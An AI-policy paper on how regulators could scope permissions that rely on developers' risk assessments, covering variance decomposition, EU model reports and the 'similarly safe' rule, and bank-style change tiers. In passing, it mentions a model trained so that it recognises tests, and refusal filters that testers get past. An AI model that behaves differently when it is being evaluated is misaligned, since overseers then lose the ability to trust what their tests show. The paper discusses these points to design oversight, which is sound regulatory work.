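Measurement researchers have split results this way for decades. In the 1960s, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced generalizability theory to study how much a person's test score depends on the person and how much on the questions, markers and occasion. They called these sources of variation facets.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies the theory to AI evaluation, describes two stages. In a G-study, researchers estimate the variance of each part. In a D-study, they use those estimates to plan a better test. For several models that answer $n_i$ questions marked by $n_r$ raters, the generalizability coefficient is

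$$G = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pi}^2/n_i + \sigma_{pr}^2/n_r + \sigma_{pir,e}^2/(n_i n_r)}$$

The term $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between models, which is what the researchers want to measure. The next two terms measure how much the models' relative standing changes with the question ($\sigma_{pi}^2$) and with the rater ($\sigma_{pr}^2$), and the last is the remaining variance. Adding questions shrinks only the terms divided by $n_i$, so if raters disagree about which model is better, a test with one rater still ranks the models badly however many questions it has.

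A regulator can use the same arithmetic to estimate the error that members of a unit share, by putting that error in place of the difference between models. For a single check, the coefficient becomes the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is the share of the variation in errors that members of a unit have in common. If $\rho = 0$, finding one member's error gives no information about the others' errors, and if $\rho = 1$, all members have the same error and one check is enough.

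### What a few checks reveal about the rest

Scale the errors so that their total variance is 1. Each error in a unit then consists of a shared part with variance $\rho$ and an individual part with variance $1-\rho$. The regulator checks $n$ members and averages their errors. The shared part survives the averaging and the individual parts partly cancel, so the average has variance $\rho + (1-\rho)/n$. An unchecked member has only the shared part in common with that average, so the covariance between them is $\rho$. The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

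$$R^2 = \frac{\rho^2}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n} = \frac{n\rho^2}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variance in an unchecked member's error that the checks predict. With three checks and $\rho = 0.6$, it is $3 \times 0.36 / 2.2 = 0.49$. With $\rho = 0.2$, it is $3 \times 0.04 / 1.4 = 0.09$.

| Checks in the unit | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.4$ | $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
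| 3 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

$R^2$ never rises above $\rho$, however many checks the regulator runs. In a poorly drawn unit, where $\rho$ is low, even unlimited checking leaves the unchecked members mostly unpredictable. Even in a good unit, plenty of doubt remains, since an $R^2$ of 0.49 cuts the typical size of the regulator's prediction error by only 29% ($\sqrt{1-0.49}$ is about 0.71). An $R^2$ of 0.09 cuts it by about 5%.

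The withdrawal rule set out earlier depends on $r$, the probability that another judgement shares a fault the regulator has found. If errors are normally distributed and a fault is an error among the worst tenth, $r$ is 0.10 at $\rho = 0$, about 0.17 at $\rho = 0.2$ and about 0.39 at $\rho = 0.6$. In the earlier example of a permission covering twelve judgements, the regulator should withdraw permission if the left-hand side of the rule exceeds 0.2. The three values of $r$ give 0.18, 0.24 and 0.44. At a correlation of 0.2, one bad check is therefore just enough to justify withdrawing permission for all twelve judgements, although the correlation is too weak for three clean checks to justify trusting the other nine.

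### One wide unit or 24 narrow ones

Widening a unit brings in more checks but makes its members less alike. In an example with invented numbers, one wide unit holds 24 narrow ones, each with several judgements. Of the variance in errors, 30% is common to the whole wide unit, a further 40% is common to each narrow unit, and the remaining 30% is individual to each judgement. The regulator has the capacity to check twelve judgements and picks one from each of twelve narrow units.

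Suppose the regulator uses only the evidence from inside each narrow unit. Two judgements in the same narrow unit share 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 of the variance, so one check gives an $R^2$ of $0.7^2 = 0.49$. In the twelve narrow units without a check, the regulator has no evidence, so $R^2$ is 0. The average over all 24 units is 0.245.

Now suppose it ignores the narrow boundaries and applies the average of all twelve checks to everyone. That average has variance $0.3 + 0.7/12 = 0.358$. A judgement in an unchecked narrow unit has covariance 0.3 with the average, so $R^2 = 0.09/0.358 = 0.251$, which matches the formula with $n = 12$ and $\rho = 0.3$. In a checked narrow unit, one of the twelve checks also shares the judgement's narrow part, which raises the covariance to $0.3 + 0.4/12 = 0.333$ and $R^2$ to 0.310. Over all 24 units, $R^2$ averages about 0.28.

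A regulator that uses both levels gives a judgement's own narrow unit more weight than the rest. Let $w_1$ be the weight on the check from that narrow unit and $w$ the weight on each of the other eleven. The weights that give the smallest prediction errors solve

$$w_1 + 3.3w = 0.7, \qquad 0.3w_1 + 4w = 0.3$$

which gives $w_1 = 0.60$ and $w = 0.03$. $R^2$ for a judgement in a checked narrow unit is then $0.60 \times 0.7 + 11 \times 0.03 \times 0.3$, or about 0.52. Judgements in unchecked units stay at 0.251, because the overall average is still the best available guide to them. The average over all 24 is about 0.39.

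The ranking of wide and narrow depends on how many checks the regulator can afford:

| Narrow units with one check | Narrow evidence alone | Wide evidence alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 24 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 12 of 24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 24 of 24 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The wide unit predicts better up to 14 checks, and the narrow units predict better from 15. Which predicts better also depends on the share of variance common to each unit. If only 0.1 of the variance were common to the wide unit and 0.6 to each narrow one, twelve checks would give the narrow units the same 0.25 and the wide unit only 0.09. Using both levels never predicts worse than using one, provided the regulator knows the shares well enough to set the weights, which is an argument for layering narrower permissions under a firm-wide requirement.

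### Studies that split evaluation results

Several studies from 2026 split the results of AI evaluations into parts in this way. None appears to split the errors in developers' own risk assessments, so they don't supply the shares a regulator would need, but they show how such estimates behave.

The closest analysis in structure is *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which covers scores for more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. The benchmark accounted for 43.1% of the variance, the contributor who submitted the model for 8.6%, the model's architecture for 4.2% and the type of deployment or tuning for 1.9%. Another 15.0% was residual, and interactions made up the rest. Contributors correspond loosely to developers and architectures to families. However, these are shares of the variance in scores, not in assessment errors, so they don't show that a permission should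 follow the developer more than the family. A hard benchmark lowers every model's score without making any assessment wrong, and contributors may differ because some train better models. The contributor groups also reflect missing documentation and withdrawn models.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 30,859 attempts at agent tasks across 22 benchmarks. It separated the model from its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and turns its outputs into actions. On nine of the benchmarks, rankings of complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, had generalizability coefficients between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models alone, which have to hold when the scaffold changes, had coefficients between 0.15 and 0.84. The same scores can therefore support a permission for a model in one scaffold but be poor evidence for a permission that covers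 any scaffold a customer might choose.

They also found that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the model coefficients by at most about 0.10. On one web-browsing benchmark, the coefficient would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. A regulator planning its checks would probably face the same choice between more tasks of one kind and more kinds of task. On every benchmark, absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings. Risk assessments compare absolute scores with thresholds, so the lower reliability figures are the relevant ones.

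Studies disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents' performance depends mainly on the base model and less on the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues found no clear difference between the overall effects of models and scaffolds, but estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds differed more than models did in which tasks they solved. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds. The scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the benchmark for 15.1%. Yet changing the scaffold moved one model's safety rate on one benchmark by as much as 47.5 percentage points. A regulator would use the scaffold's average share of the variation to choose a unit, and so could miss a large fault in one combination of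 model, scaffold and benchmark.

The evidence on risk domains is limited. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared two AI models. A statistical model that grouped tasks into benchmarks and benchmarks into domains fitted the data slightly worse than one without the domain level. This weakly suggests that knowing the domain adds little once the benchmark is known, but two AI models are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

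Official guidance is also moving towards this kind of analysis. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses tests of 22 models on three benchmarks to show how to separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. This helps an evaluator judge how precise a score is, but it leaves out the developer, the model family and the method.

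### Estimating the shares from few checks

Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient for a combined safety score. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. The study had 60,112 scored answers, but this calculation used only five models, and having many answers per model does not help much in estimating how models differ when there are so few of them.

A regulator would have the same problem. Suppose it checks two judgements in each of 24 units and the true intraclass correlation $\rho$ is 0.3. The standard error of its estimate is roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{23}$, or 0.19, so the estimate could easily be 0 or 0.6. Narrowing the range to plus or minus 0.1 would take more than 300 units with two checks each. The part due to the developer is even harder to estimate. If the EU's systemic-risk duties cover only 5 to 15 providers, the estimate will be based on at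 most 15 groups, however many models each provider releases.

Random errors in the checks also lower the measured $\rho$. If they add a quarter to the variance, a true $\rho$ of 0.6 will be measured as 0.6/1.25 = 0.48, and the unit will seem worse than it is.

Independent checks are scarce, partly because developers decide when to invite them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for third-party replication of its evaluations. The framework provided for outside evaluation when OpenAI judged that a deployment warranted deeper testing, but it included no explicit commitment to replication. Checks made under such an arrangement are not a random sample. A developer might invite outsiders mainly for its riskiest models, which it has also assessed most carefully, and the errors found there would be a poor guide to those in its routine assessments.

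In its guidance for new third-party evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, expects automated tests to be among the first they run and concentrates on existing tests. These are cheap and can be applied consistently to many models. But if the developer used the same test, the evaluator's check will have the same faults, and it will understate the error where a fault in method is most widespread.

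### Optimism across a whole developer

A developer that wants to keep its permissions has a reason to skew all its assessments in the same direction. Suppose Pellworth understates every risk by 10 points. This shifts every error equally and leaves the variances and correlations between its judgements unchanged, so a regulator that studied only how the errors vary between units would not detect the bias. Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates the general point with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are perfectly reliable but wrong.

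In a comparison of many developers, Pellworth's optimism would show up as a large developer part. If every developer were optimistic by the same 10 points, the bias would appear in the overall average $\mu$ instead, so the regulator has to look at both the average error and the spread. If Pellworth's other errors were unrelated to each other and typically about 15 points, twelve checks would detect a 10-point bias about 64% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. Correlated errors would lower that figure because the twelve checks would provide less independent information.

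Such a bias affects all of a developer's units, so withdrawing one permission removes only some of the biased judgements. None of the four choices of unit addresses the bias itself, but narrow permissions at least keep false reassurance from spreading, because the regulator draws fewer conclusions from each clean check.

Permission can also create the bias, as it probably did at the German banks. If an AI regulator estimated its variance shares before granting any permissions, it might find a small developer part and choose narrow units on that basis. The developer part could then grow once the regulator began relying on the assessments.

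### A data set that would settle the shares

To estimate the shares, a regulator would need a record of errors in which developers, families, models, domains and methods vary separately. Suppose the record covers ten developers, each with two model families and two models per family, or 40 models in all. After a developer submits its assessments, the regulator picks two of the four domains at random for each model and has an independent team assess the model in those domains, which makes 80 checks. Because the regulator picks after submission, the developer cannot take extra care over only the judgements that will be checked.

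For half of these judgements, the developer also submits a result from a different assessment method. The regulator compares both results with the same independent check, so 80 checks give it 120 measured errors. At Pellworth, this would help separate the effect of weapons from the effect of expert question sets. But any mistake in a shared check affects both comparisons and makes the two methods look more alike than they are. A different team therefore repeats 20 of the checks from scratch, so that the regulator can estimate how much the checks themselves vary and subtract that variation. The total is 100 checks a year, or just under three for each of the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit, and a thorough check could take a person months.

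Repeated runs also matter for the developer's own tests. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by a language model, ran every combination three times because researchers cannot separate an interaction from random noise with a single run. If the developer submits only one run, a fault in one family under one method will look like random noise.

The regulator does not need every combination. Hardy, Azam and colleagues were missing many combinations in their data, but could still partly separate the effects because some models and scaffolds appeared in several benchmarks. The equivalent for the regulator would be a few methods that all ten developers use and a few models that its teams check in all four domains.

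One year of this data would cover only 20 families, which would give a rough answer for families and a very rough one for developers. After five years, with 100 families, the uncertainty in a family-level correlation of 0.3 would fall to about ±0.18, if the older assessments were still comparable with the newer ones. Each record should also show whether the assessment counted towards a legal duty when the developer made it, so that the regulator could measure how much errors change after permission.

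## Permission for each model

If a regulator granted permission one model at a time, Pellworth would have to apply separately for each of its five models, and a clean record on one would not carry over to the next. The argument for granting permission this way is that nobody can measure a model's abilities until training has finished. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the unpredictability of these abilities as one of the main reasons to regulate the most advanced models separately.

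Suppose Pellworth trains a successor to its large model, and the successor can break into networks that no earlier model could. A permission for the whole family, or for the agent-task method, might already cover Pellworth's judgement that the successor is safe. If each model needs its own permission, the regulator has to examine the successor before relying on that judgement. In the error split set out earlier, this review targets the model part, $M$, which checks on other models cannot reveal.

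US law on chemicals works similarly. The Toxic Substances Control Act bars companies from making a "new chemical substance" without a licence, and the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, so anything missing from the list counts as new. The Institute for Law & AI paper suggests that "frontier model" could be defined in the same way, so that models leave the category once regulators understand them. But a chemical has a fixed structure that an inspector can check against a list, whereas a developer can change an AI model every week and keep its name.

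### The EU's report on each model

The EU already organises its risk reporting by model. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for systemic-risk models, a developer completes a full risk assessment and writes a model report before it places a model on the market. The report explains how the developer trained the model and how it differs from the developer's other models. It lists the versions on sale or in use and how their risks and safeguards differ. It also includes the test results relevant to the risks, at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each of those tests, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

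The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer said would defeat its argument has occurred.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, for instance through further training, extra tools or more computing time per answer.
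- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New research has cast doubt on the original tests or produced much better ones.

If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. For its most capable models, the developer also sends an update every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model qualifies for the lighter treatment given to models similar to a safe one.

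Even when the unit is a single model, a developer may write one report for several models if nobody could understand one model's assessment without the others. It may also reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim version at once. That delay makes sense when the developer itself decides whether to launch. Under a permission system, the regulator would need the full report before launch to make that decision.

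### What counts as one model

Training produces a set of numbers called weights, which determine how a model responds. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. They then fine-tune a checkpoint, which means training it further for a purpose such as polite conversation or legal work. They also add tools, filters and standing instructions. Any of these steps could count as creating a new model.

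Existing legal definitions mostly leave open whether a modified copy of a model counts as a separate model, because legislators wrote them to decide which models are advanced enough to regulate. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, is an exception. Its final version treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Most customised versions would fall far below those thresholds and would presumably have counted as part of the original.

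Computing power is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can verify it afterwards, but it misses changes that need little or no training. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were turning from ever-larger initial training runs to "reasoning", where a model spends more computation on each answer, and that training thresholds would therefore become a less accurate guide to ability. He also warned that a law written for models is a poor fit if the risk comes from systems and agents, which combine a model with other software.

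Pellworth's count of its own models depends on how "model" is defined. Suppose each of its five models exists as three sets of weights: the public version, a customised version for business clients and an unrestricted version for its own researchers. Each set can run with or without a tool for executing code.

| What counts as a model | Permissions | Judgements in four domains |
|---|---|---|
| Each model Pellworth names | 5 | 20 |
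| Each set of weights | 15 | 60 |
| Each set of weights with each tool setting | 30 | 120 |

The broadest definition of a model is the easiest to administer, but it gives the regulator the least reason to believe that one assessment is accurate for every version that shares a name. For example, the public version's assessment may rely on refusals that the unrestricted version lacks.

A reasonable compromise would be a permission that identifies the exact weights, tools, safeguards and limits on computation per answer. Rules like those banks already have would define which changes matter, so the developer could make some changes without a full application.

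### Versions used only inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines models that a company runs only for its own staff, partly because some of them are unrestricted versions. Such a model may have access to private code and permission to launch training runs, which outside customers don't get. Users, journalists and competitors never see it, so the regulator hears about it only from the company.

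Kwon and Casper describe a model that a developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily through February while connecting it to more tools. By March its abilities may be very different, but the developer can call each day's change immaterial. A company can also copy an assessed model into several variants that develop separately. External customers want stable versions, so regulators have natural points at which to check a public model. An internal model may have no such points, and may gradually move from experiment to daily use without anyone deciding to deploy it.

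The EU's detailed model reports are due when a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper write that for a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly receives the safety framework, which describes the developer's processes in general terms. They note that the AI Act could still cover such models, because one of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market once the provider puts a system containing it into service. They regard the boundaries as untested.

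California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act cover internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments every quarter. They must also review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Each developer sets its own criteria for when a modified model needs a new disclosure.

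A permission that began at market launch would leave the same gap, and could make it worse by giving developers a reason to keep a model internal longer. Kwon and Casper suggest basing obligations on what a system does, such as handling sensitive infrastructure or doing work the company relies on, but a regulator would struggle to verify this from outside. Kwon and Casper also mention a limit on the total computation a model uses in operation, which is easier to check but may have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

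### Release schedules and review times

Anthropic released five models between 9 June and 28 September 2026 (Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), about one every four weeks. EU banks must give their supervisors two months' notice of some model changes that are too minor to need approval. If every release had needed the same notice, about two of Anthropic's models would have been waiting at any time, and the company would often have finished a model's successor before the regulator finished with the original model.

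Regulators would probably struggle too. If a review takes three people two months, the EU's 36-person evaluation unit could complete 72 a year, doing nothing else. A developer releasing a model every four weeks needs 13 reviews a year, so between five and six such developers would take up all of the unit's time. If 15 providers, the upper end of the Code drafters' estimate, kept that pace, they would need 195. Not every developer releases so often, and reviewers would get faster with practice. But the count of releases includes only named public ones, not updates, customised versions or internal models.

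A per-model system therefore needs a way to sort changes, so that the regulator spends its time on the few that matter.

### The three tiers for European banks

EU rules have sorted banks' model changes into tiers since 2014. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical rules for bank supervisors, proposed a revision in March 2026. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) covers the rating systems that banks use for credit risk, and the EBA sent it to the European Commission for endorsement. It keeps three tiers. The percentages refer to risk-weighted assets, the total of a bank's loans after it has multiplied each by its risk weight:

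| Tier | What the bank must do | Which changes |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Get permission first | Listed fundamental changes, or a fall of at least 15% in the risk-weighted assets under that rating system, or of at least 1.5% in the whole group's total for credit risk |
| Notified beforehand | Tell the supervisor at least two months ahead | Listed lesser changes, or a fall of at least 5% under that rating system |
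| Notified afterwards | Report at least once a year | All other changes |

During the two months, the supervisor can challenge the bank's choice of tier and require the bank to apply for permission. If the bank is unsure which tier applies, it must choose the stricter one.

For changes to an existing system, only falls in risk-weighted assets count, because they reduce the capital the bank must hold. A different test applies when a bank extends a system to new kinds of loan, because the model may not work on them. The bank needs permission if the new loans add 15% or more to the system's risk-weighted assets. Below 15%, it still needs permission unless it can prove that the data behind the model represent the new loans.

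Fundamental changes need permission even if they leave the bank's capital unchanged. They include switching from the bank's own default records to external data, or from a simple linear model to a neural network. A bank also needs permission if a change fundamentally alters the ranking of its borrowers, but the bank decides how to measure that and where to set the limit. The EBA has left banks some of the discretion that Kwon and Casper criticise in the AI rules.

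The EBA made the revision largely because the number of material changes had "strained supervisory resources" and caused "undue delays" for banks. Handling banks' requests also left supervisors less capacity to investigate problems they had noticed themselves. Some of the delayed changes were repairs, so the approval process kept models with known faults in use for longer. An AI developer could likewise have to wait for approval to deploy a better safeguard.

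The EBA's main remedy was to shorten the list of changes that always need permission. Adding a new factor to a rating model, for example, would normally need only advance notice. The EBA also considered relying on the percentages alone, but calculated that this would cut the number of material changes by about 70%, which it judged unwarranted. A fundamental change to how a model ranks borrowers may have little effect on capital today but a large one at another point in the business cycle. The 70% estimate comes from a subset of supervisors' investigations between 2022 and 2024, when many banks were rebuilding their models, so future changes may differ.

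### Four AI changes in the same tiers

No regulator has applied these tiers to AI models. The assignments below are inferences from the nearest banking rule.

| Change | Nearest rule for banks | Tier | When the tier would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | A newly developed rating system needs its own permission | Permission first | Never |
| Further reinforcement learning | Re-estimating a model on more than the usual yearly data needs notice | Notice beforehand | Permission if test scores rise past a set limit |
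| New tool | Extending a system to new loans needs permission unless the old data represent them | Permission first | Notice beforehand if the original tests used a comparable tool |
| Changed refusal filter | Loosening the checks on a model needs notice, and tightening them does not | Notice beforehand if looser, afterwards if stricter | Permission if testers get past the filter much more often |

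A new base model should need permission even if it scores the same as the old one, because the current tests may not cover what is new about it. The EBA kept its list of fundamental changes for the same reason.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for successful outcomes, is harder to classify. A short run might only make a model more polite, while a long run on difficult computer tasks might teach it to work for hours without help. The developer can't classify the run until it has tested the model, and by then it has paid for the training and wants to release it. The notice period would need to start after the tests, and the notice would need to include the results.

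The test of representative data also works well for tools. Suppose Pellworth assessed its large model with a web browser and now wants to let the model run code on outside servers. The browser results are weak evidence about the risks of running code, so Pellworth should need permission. If Pellworth is replacing one browser with another, it only needs to give notice.

The filter rule should be stricter than the EBA's draft, which requires advance notice of a change to a bank's internal checks if it "unequivocally" makes them more lenient, and leaves most other changes to the checks for the yearly report. Changes to filters often have mixed effects. Pellworth might stop blocking harmless chemistry questions and, in doing so, let through a few disguised requests about nerve agents. An AI regulator should allow reporting afterwards only for changes that are clearly stricter, and treat doubtful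 ones as looser.

### A replacement for the capital threshold

A bank can run its old and new models on the same loans on the same day, and the difference in risk-weighted assets is roughly what it stands to gain. AI developers have no equally neat way to measure their gain.

Training computation is the easiest measure to verify, but according to the Institute for Law & AI paper, it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of supercomputers above a certain speed and had to keep revising the limit as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the speed measure itself became obsolete, and for several years afterwards the controls did very little.

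A measure closer to risk would be how much of its remaining room below a danger threshold a model uses up. With $T$ for the threshold and $m$ for the safety margin, as before, if the approved version scored $s_0$ and the changed version scores $s_1$, the share of the room used is

$$u = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{T - m - s_0}.$$

If the threshold is 50, the margin is 10 and the approved score is 25, the score can rise by 15 points before it reaches the margin. An update that raises it to 28 uses 20% of that room, so $u = 0.2$. In every domain where the developer relies on a low score, the regulator could require permission for updates above one value of $u$ and notice for updates above a lower value.

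Test scores are too noisy for the banks' limits of 5% and 15%. Suppose a test has 200 independent tasks and the model passes 25% of them. The standard error of one score is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/200}$, or about 3 points, and that of the difference between two such scores is about 4.3 points. That is 29% of the room, so using those limits would mean sorting updates mostly by luck. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point would take about 3,750 tasks for each version. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the number, perhaps by a lot, but few tests of dangerous abilities are likely to have thousands of good tasks.

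The measure also stops working once a model has crossed the threshold and its safety depends on safeguards. The regulator would then have to track something else, such as how often skilled testers get a harmful answer out of the model. A model could need one measure for biology and the other for cyber offence. Even with both, the regulator would need a list of changes that always require permission, because an ability that no test covers would not change either measure.

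### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration takes a different approach to products that keep changing. A company seeking authorisation for a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its submission. For software that uses AI, the plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still require a new submission.

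Pellworth could apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. Its plan might allow one update a month, using the same kinds of training task and up to a fixed amount of computation, and specify the tests Pellworth must run each time. Any update that used more than an agreed share of the remaining room would fall outside the plan. The regulator would review one plan, perhaps every six months, instead of six updates.

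Part of this already exists in the EU. Developers' model reports include a high-level description of how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and what new safeguards they plan. This description informs the AI Office but doesn't bind anyone. The EBA's draft also lets a bank divide a change into stages if introducing it takes more than a year and the bank has notified its supervisor of the plan.

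Medical devices are an easier case. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a defined use, so the agency can state in advance what accuracy an update must reach. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may not know what the model will learn from an update. An advance plan therefore suits repeated, similar changes such as filter repairs and small rounds of training, while a plan covering "improved reasoning" would permit almost any change.

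### Splitting, relabelling and switching

Any system that treats large changes more strictly than small ones gives developers a reason to make small ones. Suppose an update needs permission when it uses more than 15% of the room left below a threshold. Pellworth starts with 15 points of room and makes eight updates, each adding 1 point. Compared with the version just before it, no update uses more than 12.5% of the remaining room, so none needs permission, even though together they use more than half of the original room. If the regulator instead compares each update with the last version it approved, Pellworth has to apply at the third update, when the total reaches 20%.

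Developers can also avoid thresholds for training computation by splitting training into smaller runs. Under SB 1047, a developer could have fine-tuned a model in four runs of 2 × 10^25 operations and stayed under the fine-tuning threshold each time, unless the regulator added the runs together.

To prevent splitting, EBA rules require banks to assess modifications as one change if they are made at the same time or are of the same kind. But when a single change affects several rating systems, the bank measures it against the limits separately for each. Suppose ten systems each hold a tenth of the group's risk-weighted assets, and one change cuts those assets by 14% in every system. Each cut is below the 15% limit for a system and, at 1.4% of the group's total, below the 1.5% limit for the group. The group's total falls by 14% and no part of the change needs permission, though the bank must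 still give two months' notice. An AI developer that replaced one monitoring system serving ten models could produce the same result. The regulator should add the effects together wherever models share a component.

Pellworth could exploit version names by relabelling models, either calling a newly trained model "version 2.1" so that it passes as an update or giving an old model a new name to escape a bad record. To prevent this, the rules would ignore names and refer only to a record that Pellworth files for each version, stating which weights training started from, how much computation it has used since, and which tools and safeguards the version has. A model that started from the weights of one that had lost its permission would need new permission, whatever its name. As at the banks, somebody inside the company who did not build the model should review the classification before it goes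 to the regulator.

A developer could also submit one checkpoint and deploy another. This may be innocent, since a developer on a four-week cycle will probably have trained the model further before a two-month review ends, but a developer could also deliberately submit a copy that refuses more requests than the one customers get. To prevent this, the regulator can require a cryptographic hash of the approved weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer would have to register a separate hash for each compressed copy it runs to save money, and the regulator would need access to the servers, or to tamper-proof logs, to check the hashes.

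A hash also doesn't cover filters and standing instructions, so the regulator should test the public service as well, using ordinary customer accounts and secret prompts. If the submitted copy refuses 95% of 500 harmful requests and the public service refuses 90% of them, the gap is about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The regulator can't run this test on a model that the company uses only internally, so there it would have to rely on inspections and the company's own records of each modification.

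## Permission for a model family

A developer usually trains a large model and its smaller sibling with similar methods and data, and the same staff test both with the same tools. Anything that led Pellworth to misjudge one, such as training that taught the model to recognise tests, probably affected the other too. With a family permission, the regulator would examine Pellworth's family A once instead of reviewing each of its models.

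Permission for a model family could save a lot of staff time. In the earlier example, a review took three people two months, so reviewing every model from a developer that releases one every four weeks would take six and a half years of staff time annually. Suppose instead that the developer trains two new base models a year, the regulator reviews each of those in full, and one person spends two weeks on each of the other eleven releases, checking that it belongs to its family. That would take about 1.4 years of staff time annually.

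EU rules contain something close to a model family in two places, with different boundaries. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models. (Pre-training is the first stage of training, before a developer shapes how the model behaves.) Pellworth's large model and its update would count as one model, while the smaller sibling would be a separate one if Pellworth had pre-trained it separately. The Code of Practice goes by whether two models resemble each other, even if they come from different pre-training runs.

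### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

The Code lets a developer do less work on a model that resembles one it has already assessed. The rule that Samwald and colleagues drafted applies to one risk at a time, so a model can count as similar for biological weapons and still need a full assessment for cyber offence.

The developer first chooses a "safe reference model". This model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its report, unless the model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the model's characteristics well. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models and for any other model that the developer could assess in full, weights included. There must also be no other reasonable grounds for believing that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

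The developer then compares the new model with the reference model. The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- After identifying the new model's risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, give or take a negligible error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
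- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The developer has to allow a wide enough margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. Both sides of the comparison are single versions, so a version with looser safeguards needs its own comparison. If the new model qualifies, several duties become lighter:

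| Duty | For a similar model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Not required |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required |
| Update the report on a top model every six months | Not required if the model is similar for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report where needed to reduce risk | Not required |

The developer must still send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. It must also still do internal testing, though perhaps only in a limited form. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the others, the speaker says, it has "very few specific things to do" on them. The Code's text partly supports that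 reading, because a developer need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

The developer, not the AI Office, decides whether a model qualifies. A reference model can lose its status, for example if an incident gives reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the full assessment. A company that released a model every four weeks could add six more models in that time. This grace period does not seem to cover a similar model that itself changes. If Pellworth gave its smaller sibling a new tool and the third condition no longer held, the lighter duties would presumably end at once.

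The benchmark condition has a weakness that a family permission would share. Let $c_R$ and $c_S$ be the true abilities of the reference model and the sibling, $e_R$ and $e_S$ the amounts that weak elicitation hides, and $t$ the tolerance. The sibling passes when

$$c_S - c_R \le (e_S - e_R) + t.$$

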